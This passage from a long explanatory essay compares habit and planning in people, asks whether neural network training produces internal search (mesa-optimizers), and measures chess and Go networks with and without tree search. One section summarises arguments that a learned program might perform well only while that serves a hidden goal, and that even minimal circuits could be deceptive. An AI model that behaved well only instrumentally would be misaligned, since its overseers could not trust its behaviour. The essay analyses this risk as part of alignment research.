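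In 2017 the same three researchers varied the size of the reward from trial to trial. Larger rewards led people to plan more in a version of the task where planning increased their winnings, but not in a version where it didn't. People therefore seem to weigh what planning would add, as the time-cost rule requires, rather than just trying harder whenever there is more money to win. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) concluded in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* that people also count a plan's complexity against it when they choose between strategies. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust their strategy to the situation, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between habit and planning.

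### Habit or misunderstanding?

A more basic objection is that the apparent habits in the two-step task may not be habits. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people made mainly model-based choices once they had more detailed instructions. As the researchers recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had set out to study habits, but neither strategy could explain their results, and they decided that participants had misunderstood the task. When they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story in which every event had a physical cause, they were surprised to find that the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

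They also showed by simulation that a planner with a false model of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. For example, a participant who believes that symbol A is lucky in itself will choose it again after a win, even if the transition was rare. The analysis counts this as habit, although the participant is planning with a false model.

Later experiments give this objection only partial support. When another laboratory repeated the experiment with 59 people and the same improved instructions, it again found a mixture of the two strategies, even after excluding participants who had failed a comprehension question. The participants in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), who had alcohol use disorder, also mixed the two strategies, giving planning an average weight of 0.63.

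Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task with almost no explanation. The volunteers' choices were purely model-free at first, and after two more sessions of 300 trials each, only 10 volunteers were using model-based control. The researchers then explained the structure of the task to some of them, and planning increased sharply. False models of the kind Hare and Feher da Silva proposed fitted the earlier choices worse than ordinary model-free learning did.

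The volunteers had learned some of the structure but did not use it to choose. In the first session they pressed the second key in about 400 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one, so they were already preparing for the usual outcome. Having a model that helps with one kind of prediction does not guarantee that a person can plan with it. In these experiments, a few sentences of explanation did more than hundreds of trials to help people plan with the model.

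### Solutions between habit and planning

Besides storing finished values or searching a tree when a decision comes up, a brain can store part of the calculation or do the calculation earlier.

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores where each situation tends to lead. For every pair of states it keeps a number M(s, s′), the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then a simple sum:

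V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′, and r(s′) is the current reward in each. Suppose the left arm of a maze leads to sugar water and the right arm to pellets. If pellets make the rat ill, it only has to change r for the pellet room, and the value of the right arm falls immediately without any search. But if the experimenters swap the two rooms, M is out of date, and the rat will head for the wrong arm until it has walked the maze again. M also depends on the rat's usual behaviour, so the values computed from it can be wrong when a new goal requires a different route.

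Researchers can detect use of the successor representation by comparing how people adjust to changed rewards and to changed routes between states, since a full planner who has learned of a change should cope with either kind equally well. Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. They still adjusted somewhat to new routes, so the successor representation cannot have been their only method.

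The other possibility is to plan in advance. In *Dyna*, a method that Richard Sutton published around 1990, the learner uses its model between decisions to generate imagined experience, and updates its stored values as if the experience were real:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r̂ + V(ŝ′) − Q(s, a) ]

The hats mark the model's predictions, and α sets the size of each correction. The rat's stored value for pressing is 1, but the food is now worth −1. If α is 0.5 and the trial ends with the food, three imagined presses lower the stored value to 0, then −0.5, then −0.75. The next time the rat sees the lever, it avoids pressing without planning at that moment. The Dreamer agents use this kind of background planning on a much larger scale.

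Brains may do something similar through *replay*, in which hippocampal cells that represent places fire in sequences matching routes the animal has taken or could take. Some sequences occur when an animal stops at a junction, which is consistent with planning at the moment of choice, and others occur during rest. In people, Gershman, Markman and Otto (2012) tested the idea by changing the value of a later state and seeing whether people revised their earlier choices, sometimes under mental load. The results fit cooperation between stored values and the model better than competition. In the cooperative account, stored values control the choice, and the model trains those values by replaying and simulating experience.

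This makes the behavioural tests harder to interpret. An animal that passes the devaluation test has used a model at some point, but not necessarily when it made the choice. The same applies to the two-step task, where a participant could update stored values in the pause between trials. Overtrained rats keep pressing after devaluation, which shows that offline updating, if it happens at all, does not change every stored value in time.

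### Experts plan further ahead

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that experts search more than beginners, which suggests that practice does not simply move control from planning to habit. Participants played a version of noughts and crosses on a four-by-nine board, aiming to get four in a row. The researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores positions by counting patterns, extends the most promising line, drops branches that look poor and sometimes misses a pattern. Although they fitted it to moves alone, it also predicted how long people took and where they looked.

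Over five sessions, the estimated planning depth of 30 players rose by about one move, and they played faster. Their strength grew by 90 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players did not get better at judging each pattern's value. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, who started with poorer judgement, planning depth, pattern detection and judgement of value all improved over 100 games.

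The absolute depths, between four and six moves, are less certain than the trend. They exceed what players report, and they are lower if the program stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. In a separate experiment, players with 20 seconds per move searched deeper than players with five but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study by van Opheusden and colleagues in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from look-ahead. The results suggest that the two work together. Stronger players were better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that matter for judging a position. If they also recognize those patterns faster, they can judge more positions per second and search deeper in the same time. In that case, practice has expanded the search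 by making part of it automatic.

Beginners seem to plan much less deeply than experienced players. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) finds that people judge unfamiliar games by quick, shallow simulation, whereas a model of experienced players searches about five moves deep. People can also adjust their planning depth from problem to problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants planned routes to collect gems on a map. For problems requiring each depth from one to eight, the planner that best matched participants' first attempts had the minimum depth needed to solve the problem.

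The rule of planning only when the benefit justifies the time can accommodate both the overtrained rat and the expert player. The rat meets the same lever hundreds of times, so the lever's stored value becomes reliable and planning no longer improves the rat's choice. Four-in-a-row has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, and beyond the opening a player rarely sees the same one twice. Stored values for whole positions therefore never become reliable enough to replace search, but stored patterns make each step of the search faster, so looking further ahead takes less time.

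## Why training might produce search, and why it might produce stored rules

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces error on training examples. The network can end up with any procedure that scores well and that a series of small adjustments can reach.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that searches. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a learned optimizer, or *mesa-optimizer*, and the process that trained it is the *base optimizer*. Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle,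 but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a shape that would work.

### The case for search

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any given level of performance requires a minimum amount of optimization, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining policies. The base optimizer can do this work during training, or the network can do it when it acts. Noughts and crosses requires no search at run time because simple rules give perfect play. In a more varied environment, training has to spread its work over many situations, while a network that searches can devote all of its run-time work to the situation it is in.

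They express this in a toy model. An environment has N situations, each needing a completely different policy, and training supplies P bits of optimization in total. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search in each situation uses up f(x) of those bits. The rest goes into tuning rules, divided equally among the situations. Training then selects

x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

Suppose P is 10,000 and each bit of run-time search takes 100 bits of training. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 1,000 bits. An ability to search with 20 bits would use 2,000 bits of training and leave each situation with 800 + 20 = 820, so tuning alone is better. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives each one only 10 bits, and the same ability raises that to 8 + 20 = 28. In this model, with N situations, one more bit of search helps when it takes fewer than N bits of training.

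The argument depends heavily on the assumption that situations have nothing in common. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. If rules learned for one situation help in others, training does not have to divide its work N ways. The model also needs an upper limit on x, because a network has limited computation at run time.

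Training might also produce search because it tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be a short encoding of a very long list of rules. Instead of storing a move for every chess position, a network could store how the pieces move, a way to judge positions and a procedure for looking ahead. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher quoted in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022), went further. He thought we could probably rule out a network made of many situation-specific computations, because a search with a simple objective encodes the same policy much more compactly.

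Whether training produces search or stored rules depends on how varied the training tasks are. A network trained on one narrow task gets no benefit from being able to solve others, and a rule for that task may be shorter than a search procedure. But Hubinger and colleagues think that a strong enough preference for short programs could produce search even when the training environment contains a single maze.

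One argument that training might produce search is that a network trained to predict people may have to model how people plan, and could then use the same machinery for its own choices. One commenter objected that a system able to reason about photosynthesis cannot thereby photosynthesize. The comparison is imperfect, because simulating a planner in detail does involve planning, but a network might predict people well enough without such a detailed simulation.

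Another commenter questioned whether search generalizes as well as the argument requires. Search does so only if the network correctly identifies its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games built in, but if a network has to learn its own model of the world, that model may fail in unfamiliar situations, just as a learned policy would.

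### The case for stored rules

Vendrov argues that the compression argument applies better to human programmers than to gradient descent. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs much more than computer time. An extreme example is bogosort, a very short sorting program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. For ten items, that takes 3.6 million shuffles on average.

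Gradient descent trains a network with fixed limits on compute and memory. In Vendrov's illustration, the network has at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. If it uses some of these resources to generate candidates and reject most of them, it has less left for running a better policy. Search has a shorter description, but this is no advantage because the network has the same number of parameters either way. Training also doesn't reward the ability to handle situations that never come up during training.

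The architecture makes search harder still. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that it is quite hard for a network to contain a powerful optimizer when its forward pass has a fixed length, no recurrence and no support for branching. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, add that the layers of a transformer do not share weights. If a search evaluates positions at ten depths in the network, training has to produce ten separate evaluators. A two-line loop in code can therefore need many parameters in a transformer, which weakens the claim that search is the compact option.

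Gradient descent also has to reach search through small improvements, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call *reachability*. An optimizer has several interdependent parts, and much of it may have to be in place before performance improves at all, whereas a set of rules can grow one rule at a time, with each rule reducing the error a little. Hubinger and colleagues also expected that when training uses vastly more computation than running the network, as it did for many systems in 2019, most of the optimization would happen during training and produce a network of highly tuned heuristics.

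One reply to Vendrov was that gradient descent favours behaviours with short descriptions, even though it doesn't measure description length. More of the possible parameter settings produce simple behaviours, so a search that starts from random parameters is more likely to find them. Vendrov answered that training favours functions with a low norm (roughly, small parameters), which need not have short descriptions. He gave the example of a network that consists of a single square matrix, where almost every setting produces a behaviour that takes as much space to describe as the matrix itself. Neither side showed which kind of simplicity matters in a large network.

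In another reply, a commenter argued that a bundle of heuristics could not build a steam engine unless it had first acquired the right heuristics through long trial and error. Vendrov credited human success mainly to culture, which accumulates knowledge over generations, and the commenter answered that search could matter as well. Vendrov also gave another reason not to infer much about networks from human planning. Evolution has to specify the brain through the bottleneck of DNA, which favours compact designs, while gradient descent sets each parameter directly and is not under that pressure.

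A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* proposed a game as a counterexample to the idea that rules alone are enough for every task. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn the scrambling function SHA-256 replaces the string with its output. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides who wins. The players seem to have to try the sequences, because nobody knows a rule of thumb that predicts the function's output. But if the game always starts from the same string, there are only 1,023 positions in which someone has to move, and a small table can hold the best move for each. A table won't work if the starting string is random, but a network with 50 serial steps probably couldn't do the search either, because SHA-256 mixes its input in 64 successive rounds, so ten turns take 640 rounds.

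### A maze of 10,000 cells

The tradeoff is easiest to measure in a maze. Suppose an agent has to reach whatever goal it is given in a fixed maze of 100 by 100 cells, choosing one of four directions at each cell.

A policy of stored rules can be a table with one entry for each combination of the agent's cell and its goal. With 10,000 cells and 10,000 goals, that makes 100 million entries. Each entry picks one of four directions, which takes two bits, so the table takes up 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. Choosing a move takes one look-up.

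A search program can store the walls instead. A wall could stand in 19,800 places between neighbouring cells, and storing one bit for each takes about 2.5 kilobytes. A *breadth-first search* adds perhaps another 500 bytes. It marks the goal, then every open cell one step from the goal, then every open cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the agent. The agent then moves to a neighbouring cell that was marked one round earlier. Parallel hardware can mark a whole round of cells at once, but each round depends on the previous one. The number of sequential rounds therefore grows with the length of the route, which can be thousands of steps in a winding maze.

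An agent can combine stored moves with search by using *landmarks*, which here are 100 chosen cells. It stores the best move from every cell towards each landmark, which takes 250 kilobytes. It also stores which landmark is nearest to each possible goal. At each move, it searches up to 100 steps outwards from the goal. If the search reaches the agent's cell, the agent follows the route found. If not, it looks up the move towards the goal's landmark. In any maze without sealed-off areas, 100 well-placed landmarks are enough to put every cell within 100 steps of one. If the maze has loops, the agent's route may not be the shortest, but it is at most 200 steps longer than the shortest one.

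| Method | Memory | Sequential steps per move, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 25 megabytes | 1 |
| 1,000 landmarks | 2.5 megabytes | about 10 |
| 100 landmarks | 260 kilobytes | about 100 |
| Wall map and search | 3 kilobytes | thousands |

A preference for short programs favours the wall map, which is about 8,000 times smaller than the table. But a limit of 50 steps rules out the map unless the goal is within about 50 steps of the agent. The table and the 1,000 landmarks both work within that limit.

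A network could also take fewer steps by doing more in parallel. Once it has computed all distances between cells up to some length, it can find those up to twice that length by trying every cell as a halfway point. Fourteen rounds of this would cover the whole maze. But each round compares a trillion combinations of start, halfway point and goal, which is 10,000 times the work Vendrov's budget allows in one step.

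The maze also shows why variety matters for compression. If the agent only ever travels from one start to one goal, it can store the route, and 5,000 moves take at most 10,000 bits. The wall map and search program together take about 24,000 bits, which is less than three unrelated routes of that length would take. In Hubinger and colleagues' single-maze example, search is shorter even for one route because the maze is part of the input, so the program stores only the solver, which takes about 4,000 bits.

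Gradient descent could build the table entry by entry. It might also build the search gradually, since a search that reaches only three cells from the goal is already useful for nearby goals, and each further layer could extend it by a cell. In this case at least, stored rules are not clearly easier for gradient descent to find. Learning the search also takes less experience, because the agent only has to find out about 19,800 possible walls, while a table with no shortcuts needs 100 million entries.

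### Simplicity priors and speed priors

A *prior* is a preference among programs that applies before anyone looks at how well they perform. A *simplicity prior* favours short programs. In its standard form, each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, however long the program takes to run. A *speed prior* penalizes running time. One way to combine the two is to give each program a cost

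cost = ℓ + λ · t

where ℓ is its length in bits, t is the number of sequential steps it takes, and λ sets how many bits one step is worth. If λ is zero, this is a pure simplicity prior, and the wall map wins. Suppose the longest search takes 5,000 steps. Once λ rises above about 420, the 100 landmarks have a lower cost than the wall map. At a million bits per step, the 1,000 landmarks are best, and the full table wins only when a step is worth more than about 20 million bits. A moderate speed penalty therefore favours a shorter search with stored help rather than no search at all.

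Hubinger and colleagues expected penalties on an algorithm's length to favour learned optimizers and penalties on its running time to discourage them, since a network with little time to compute does better with answers prepared during training. They noted that weight sharing between parts of a network and penalties on large parameters both encourage simplicity. Memory that lasts from one step to the next loosens the time limit, because the network can save intermediate results and continue later. They also noted that a network has less need to learn a tree search if engineers build one into the system.

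Ordinary training doesn't quite match either prior. As Vendrov notes, gradient descent holds time and memory fixed instead of penalizing their use. A 50-layer network isn't penalized for using all its layers, but it can't add more. Search that fits within those layers may therefore have little disadvantage if they would otherwise go unused. The network can't run a search that needs more steps than the layers allow, however simple the search is.

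### Fast programs can still be harmful

If simplicity favours search, and some learned searches would pursue the wrong objective, a speed prior looks like a safety measure. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *Open question* (2018). He was concerned about a program that predicts well only because good predictions serve some other goal, and that might stop predicting well when they no longer do. Such a program has to compute whether to predict well. A smaller program could skip that step and just predict well, so the most efficient program should have no hidden goal.

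He asked whether the smallest *boolean circuit* that solves a problem could be harmful in this way. Boolean circuits are loop-free networks of simple logic gates, and their size is the total number of gates, not the number of sequential steps. A circuit that stored the full maze table would take very few sequential steps but need room for up to 100 million entries, so a preference for few steps and a preference for small circuits can favour different designs.

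In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argued that the smallest circuit could be harmful. Some tasks require learning something new, such as how to classify an image using labelled examples supplied with it. With enough such tasks, the smallest circuit may be one that trains a model on the examples it receives and then runs that model. The circuit as a whole is efficient, but the models it produces need not be. If its learning procedure picks models for their simplicity, it may pick one that behaves well only while that serves another goal.

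The formal argument starts with a set of tasks that the smallest circuit solves by finding a policy and running it, with the assumption that the policy it finds for one of them is harmful. The tasks are then combined into one large task in which each keeps its own states. The same circuit is the smallest one for the combined task, so the smallest circuit for that task is harmful on some inputs. One commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of harm, so it would work for any other trait. The proof therefore shows that if a trait appears in such a collection of tasks, it also appears in a single task, and the argument depends entirely on whether such a collection exists.

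Another commenter doubted this, arguing that people train models because they don't know how to write the solution down, and that a program that already contained the solution would be faster than one that had to learn it. Such a program could identify which task it faced and apply the right stored policy. Hubinger replied that stored policies take up more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure stays the same size. He thought that for a large enough collection of functions with a single valley, it would be hard to do better than a general method that moves downhill to the lowest point. The commenter accepted that a plain lookup table would lose in such cases but still expected good direct heuristics to beat general learning.

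So a speed prior does not guarantee harmless programs, although Hubinger left open whether a speed penalty could be part of a solution. Christiano thought the question had little direct practical importance because almost all realistic learning procedures also involve a strong simplicity prior.

### What counts as search

Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly because they used the word "search" differently. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best one, and he considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth meant a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. On his view, listing actions and checking their consequences is the crudest way to do this. People facing a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and check few complete solutions. Wentworth counted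 that as search, but Vendrov called it "not very search-like".

Both definitions have awkward cases. It seems odd to call Gauss-Jordan elimination search, because this standard method for solving sets of linear equations computes the answer directly, without trying any wrong ones. Another commenter complained that Wentworth's definition covers almost any way to solve a problem, including look-up tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems.

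In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski had drawn a related distinction. A *selection* process can try many options, get feedback on each and output one. A *control* process acts once at each moment and can't go back to try another action. Thermostats and guided missiles are both controllers. A missile may predict where its target will be, but it can compute its course from a formula without comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller that uses a selection process to choose its moves. Demski criticized Hubinger and colleagues for limiting their definition of an optimizer to selection, since a powerful controller could also cause serious trouble.

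NicholasKees and janus describe forms of search that would be hard to recognize inside a network. A chess player can look for threats instead of moves. Finding a threat rules out many moves, because any good plan has to deal with it. Someone planning a long trip knows they will have to book a flight and get to the airport, almost regardless of the destination. In both cases the candidates are constraints or parts of a plan, so a researcher who looks only for a list of possible moves inside the network would miss them.

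A later post, *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), tried to define search in a way that would cover every case, but judged the definition too broad to help anyone identify search in a network. It suggests looking for separate steps, such as generating, scoring or eliminating options. That might be easier, but a network could score a single option without comparing it with another, so finding one step would not show that the network searches in the narrow sense.

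The case for stored rules is strongest against explicit search, the narrow kind that compares candidates by score, especially when there are many candidates. It is much weaker against search in the broad sense, which includes any general method that uses predicted consequences. Vendrov says his argument does not rule out networks with goal-directed behaviour or internal representations of outcomes.

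### What each side predicts

| Question | If training favours search | If training favours stored rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network handle different games with the same machinery? | Yes, one procedure that accepts different goals | No, largely separate rules for each game |
| How does it solve small optimization puzzles? | With a general algorithm | With heuristics that resemble parts of one |
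| How does it do in unfamiliar situations? | Well, as long as its model of the situation is accurate | Worse the less they resemble training |
| How does planning ability develop? | Possibly in a jump, once the parts work together | Gradually |

The predictions about different games, puzzles and gradual development come from *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which takes a position between the two camps. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move, which is too little time for a tree search, but who has learned heuristics from years of searching at leisure. On this view, a network would contain a messy stack of heuristics, some of which do part of the work of a search. One of its tests is the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The post predicts that trained networks will not rediscover the standard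 exact methods. A commenter expected that they would if they had enough layers for the size of the problem.

The two sides agree more about extreme cases. Vendrov accepts that training may well produce search in randomized mazes, where there are few shortcuts and search takes little computation compared with the alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues accept that simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses.

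The effect of network size is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a larger network can represent more algorithms, so it is more likely to find an optimizer if one is useful. They also note that a small network is under more pressure to compress its policy, which favours search too. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* predicted that if a chess network turns out to perform something like a tree search, a larger network trained in the same way might not, because it would have room to store enough rules instead.

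## How strongly chess and Go networks play without tree search

Engineers can switch off the tree search in programs like AlphaZero and let the network choose each move by itself. They can then compare its results with and without search to measure directly how well it plays from stored answers alone.

### How the network learns from the search

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a Go position and returns a probability p(a) for each move a, and an estimate v of the result. During training, the program played against itself and ran 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search before every move. Silver and colleagues converted the visit counts from each search into a new set of probabilities, m(a), which are roughly each move's share of the visits. They then adjusted the network to reduce

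loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ m(a) · log p(a)

plus a penalty on large parameters. The actual result of the game is z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term pulls v towards the result, and the second pulls the network's probabilities towards those from the search.

In the chess position with the knight on c7, the invented policy network gave rook to e8 a probability of 0.6, pawn to h3 0.3 and rook to e7 0.1. If 400 simulations visit the pawn move 320 times and each rook move 40 times, the targets are 0.8 for the pawn move and 0.1 for each rook move. The second term of the loss is 1.24 with the old probabilities and would be 0.64 if the network matched the targets. Gradient descent moves the network part of the way toward them. Because the same parameters handle every position, the change can also affect other positions where a piece guards the back rank. The next search in such a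 position starts from better probabilities and uses fewer simulations on the losing check.

*Distillation* means training a network to reproduce directly the results of a slower procedure. AlphaGo Zero continually distills its own search into its policy. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) developed the same idea as *expert iteration*, calling the network the apprentice and the tree search the expert. In each round, the apprentice plays games to supply positions, the expert searches each position, and a new apprentice learns from the results and then guides the next expert. The apprentice complements the expert because, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains, a search finds strong actions for one position but learns nothing that carries over to others.

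Anthony and colleagues first tried the imitation step alone in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their expert was a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. After learning from about 400,000 searched positions, the apprentice network won 87 of 162 games against this expert, so a policy can match the search it learned from. But a search guided by an apprentice network won 97 per cent of its games against the plain search. Because a network that matches its expert can also guide a stronger search, a policy may keep improving and still play worse than the search it guides.

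### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues tested the final version of AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with five seconds per move. With search, the program reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. That rate is too low to measure in a direct match, so the estimate depends on games against programs of intermediate strength.

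AlphaGo Zero's network was still a strong player without search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, scored 3,144 in the same tournament while running its search on 176 graphics processors. Based on their ratings, the network would be expected to take about 37 per cent of the points against AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, scored 3,739.

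Ruoss and colleagues ran a chess tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The value-only versions still search one half-move deep. The program generates the position after each legal move, rates them all and picks the move that leads to the highest-rated one, which takes about 30 network runs. Only the policy versions choose a move in a single forward pass.

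Tree search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Without search, Leela's policy would score about 4 per cent against Leela with search, but it came within 180 points of AlphaZero with search. A better network can therefore provide much of the strength that an older program gets from search, though adding search would still improve it.

The gap between playing with and without search also depends on how much search is used. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that scored 1,658 on its own benchmark with the policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Most of the gain came at lower search counts, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

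### A network trained on 15 billion engine scores

Ruoss and colleagues trained their own networks without self-play, on ChessBench, the dataset of 15.3 billion Stockfish scores described earlier. Its positions come from ten million human games on Lichess. The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, takes a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. It compares candidate moves, as a search does, but never generates the positions they lead to, so the forward pass has to account for any effect of the opponent's best reply on the score.

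This network reached 2299 in the tournament. Stockfish reached 2711 with the same time per move as when it labelled the data. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right.

Memorizing positions cannot explain these results, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data and the network solved thousands of puzzles it had never seen. In a separate test set of positions from ordinary games, 14.7 per cent were in the training data, mostly from the opening moves, but almost every new game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained.

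This rules out a look-up table of whole positions, but the network could still have stored patterns that recur in many positions, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that they distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into the network. But their evidence concerns only the network's outputs, and a network can approximate an algorithm's results without following its steps.

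They also varied the number of layers in smaller networks while holding the number of parameters fixed. Networks solved 55 per cent of puzzles with 2 layers, 41 per cent with 4, 80 per cent with 8, 81 per cent with 16 and 80 per cent with 32. The network seems to need a certain number of sequential steps, but going beyond 16 layers did not help, perhaps because each layer had to be narrower.

### Why people and programs give different ratings

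On Lichess, the largest network earned a rating of 2895 in blitz (games of a few minutes) against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues used the 2299 to fix the tournament scale, so the network's tournament rating is the same. Stockfish, its teacher, was rated 2711 in the tournament, 412 points higher. Comparing that 2711 with the network's 2895 against people would wrongly suggest that the network had overtaken Stockfish.

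"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" gives three possible reasons why its network earned a higher Lichess rating against people than against programs. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Finally, people tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on, and the network could switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. This happened because the training data scored every forced mate as 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or five, so the network did not learn to prefer the faster win.

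Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed this by using Stockfish, a search engine, to help finish some games that the network was already winning. When the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, Stockfish checked those estimates and, if it confirmed them, chose among the moves.

The label "grandmaster level" comes from the network's rating against people. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings run well above those from in-person games, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The only result they know of against a person outside Lichess is a match in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a Leela network without search won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

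### Reading the remaining gap

At 412 Elo points behind, the network would score about 8.5 per cent against the engine that labelled its data. Larger networks played better, with diminishing returns, as those with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters were rated 2025, 2259 and 2299. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether even larger networks would close the gap or new designs would be needed.

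The gap between Stockfish and the network is a poor measure of what search adds, because the two also differ in other ways. For example, Stockfish has access to the earlier moves of the game, while the network receives only the current position. The network therefore cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for moves that would immediately cause such a draw, but the network still could not plan to avoid being forced into one. Comparing AlphaZero or Leela with and without search isolates the effect of search better, because the network stays the same.

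Miłosz and colleagues argue that even those comparisons might be unfair to the policy. Visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move for a player who won't search afterwards. The training games also come from a program that searches, so their positions differ from those a weaker player without search would reach. To correct both problems, they trained a Leela network further by having it play itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its rating had risen by only about 17 points. Longer training might do more, but so far there is little evidence that these problems explain a gap of several hundred points.

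### Leela's newer networks

Leela's networks have since become stronger and need less computation to run. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, February 2024) reported that Leela's BT4 network, running once per move, solved more hard puzzles than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network did by scoring every legal move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) rated the policy of a similar network at 2347.

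*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 for a Leela network's policy alone and 2466 when the network evaluates the position after each legal move. It fixes DeepMind's network at 2299, the rating Ruoss and colleagues gave it. The margins of error are nearly ±40 points, so the policy's lead over DeepMind's network is real but modest, and its gain since 2024 may be noise. The saving in computation is much larger, since the policy needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move and DeepMind's network needs 427 billion. Much of the improvement came from a design that treats each square as a separate input and adapts to how the pieces move.

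This network also learned from search, because it was trained on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full engine, which uses search, the engine gained more than 100 points over a version with an older network. Search was still useful, and engines that use it remain far ahead of the field. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3444 for Leela and 3652 for Stockfish on a computer chess rating list in April 2026, though that scale is not comparable with the tournament ratings above.

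Forced mates show more clearly where a policy fails. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's 15-layer BT4 network on positions where the player to move can force mate in one to five moves. The network had to find a winning move at every turn.

| Moves to mate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The decline is partly due to longer mates giving the network more chances to go wrong. Its accuracy on the first move alone can be estimated, because a correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as the mates in four in the test, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75 per cent of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 94 per cent for a mate in three. The network is therefore less reliable even on the first move when the win is further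 away, which is where a search would help most.

Good results on puzzles do not guarantee strong play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a large puzzle set rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. Systems with equal puzzle scores, like DeepMind's network and AlphaZero with search, can therefore differ greatly in playing strength.

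### Exchanging training for search

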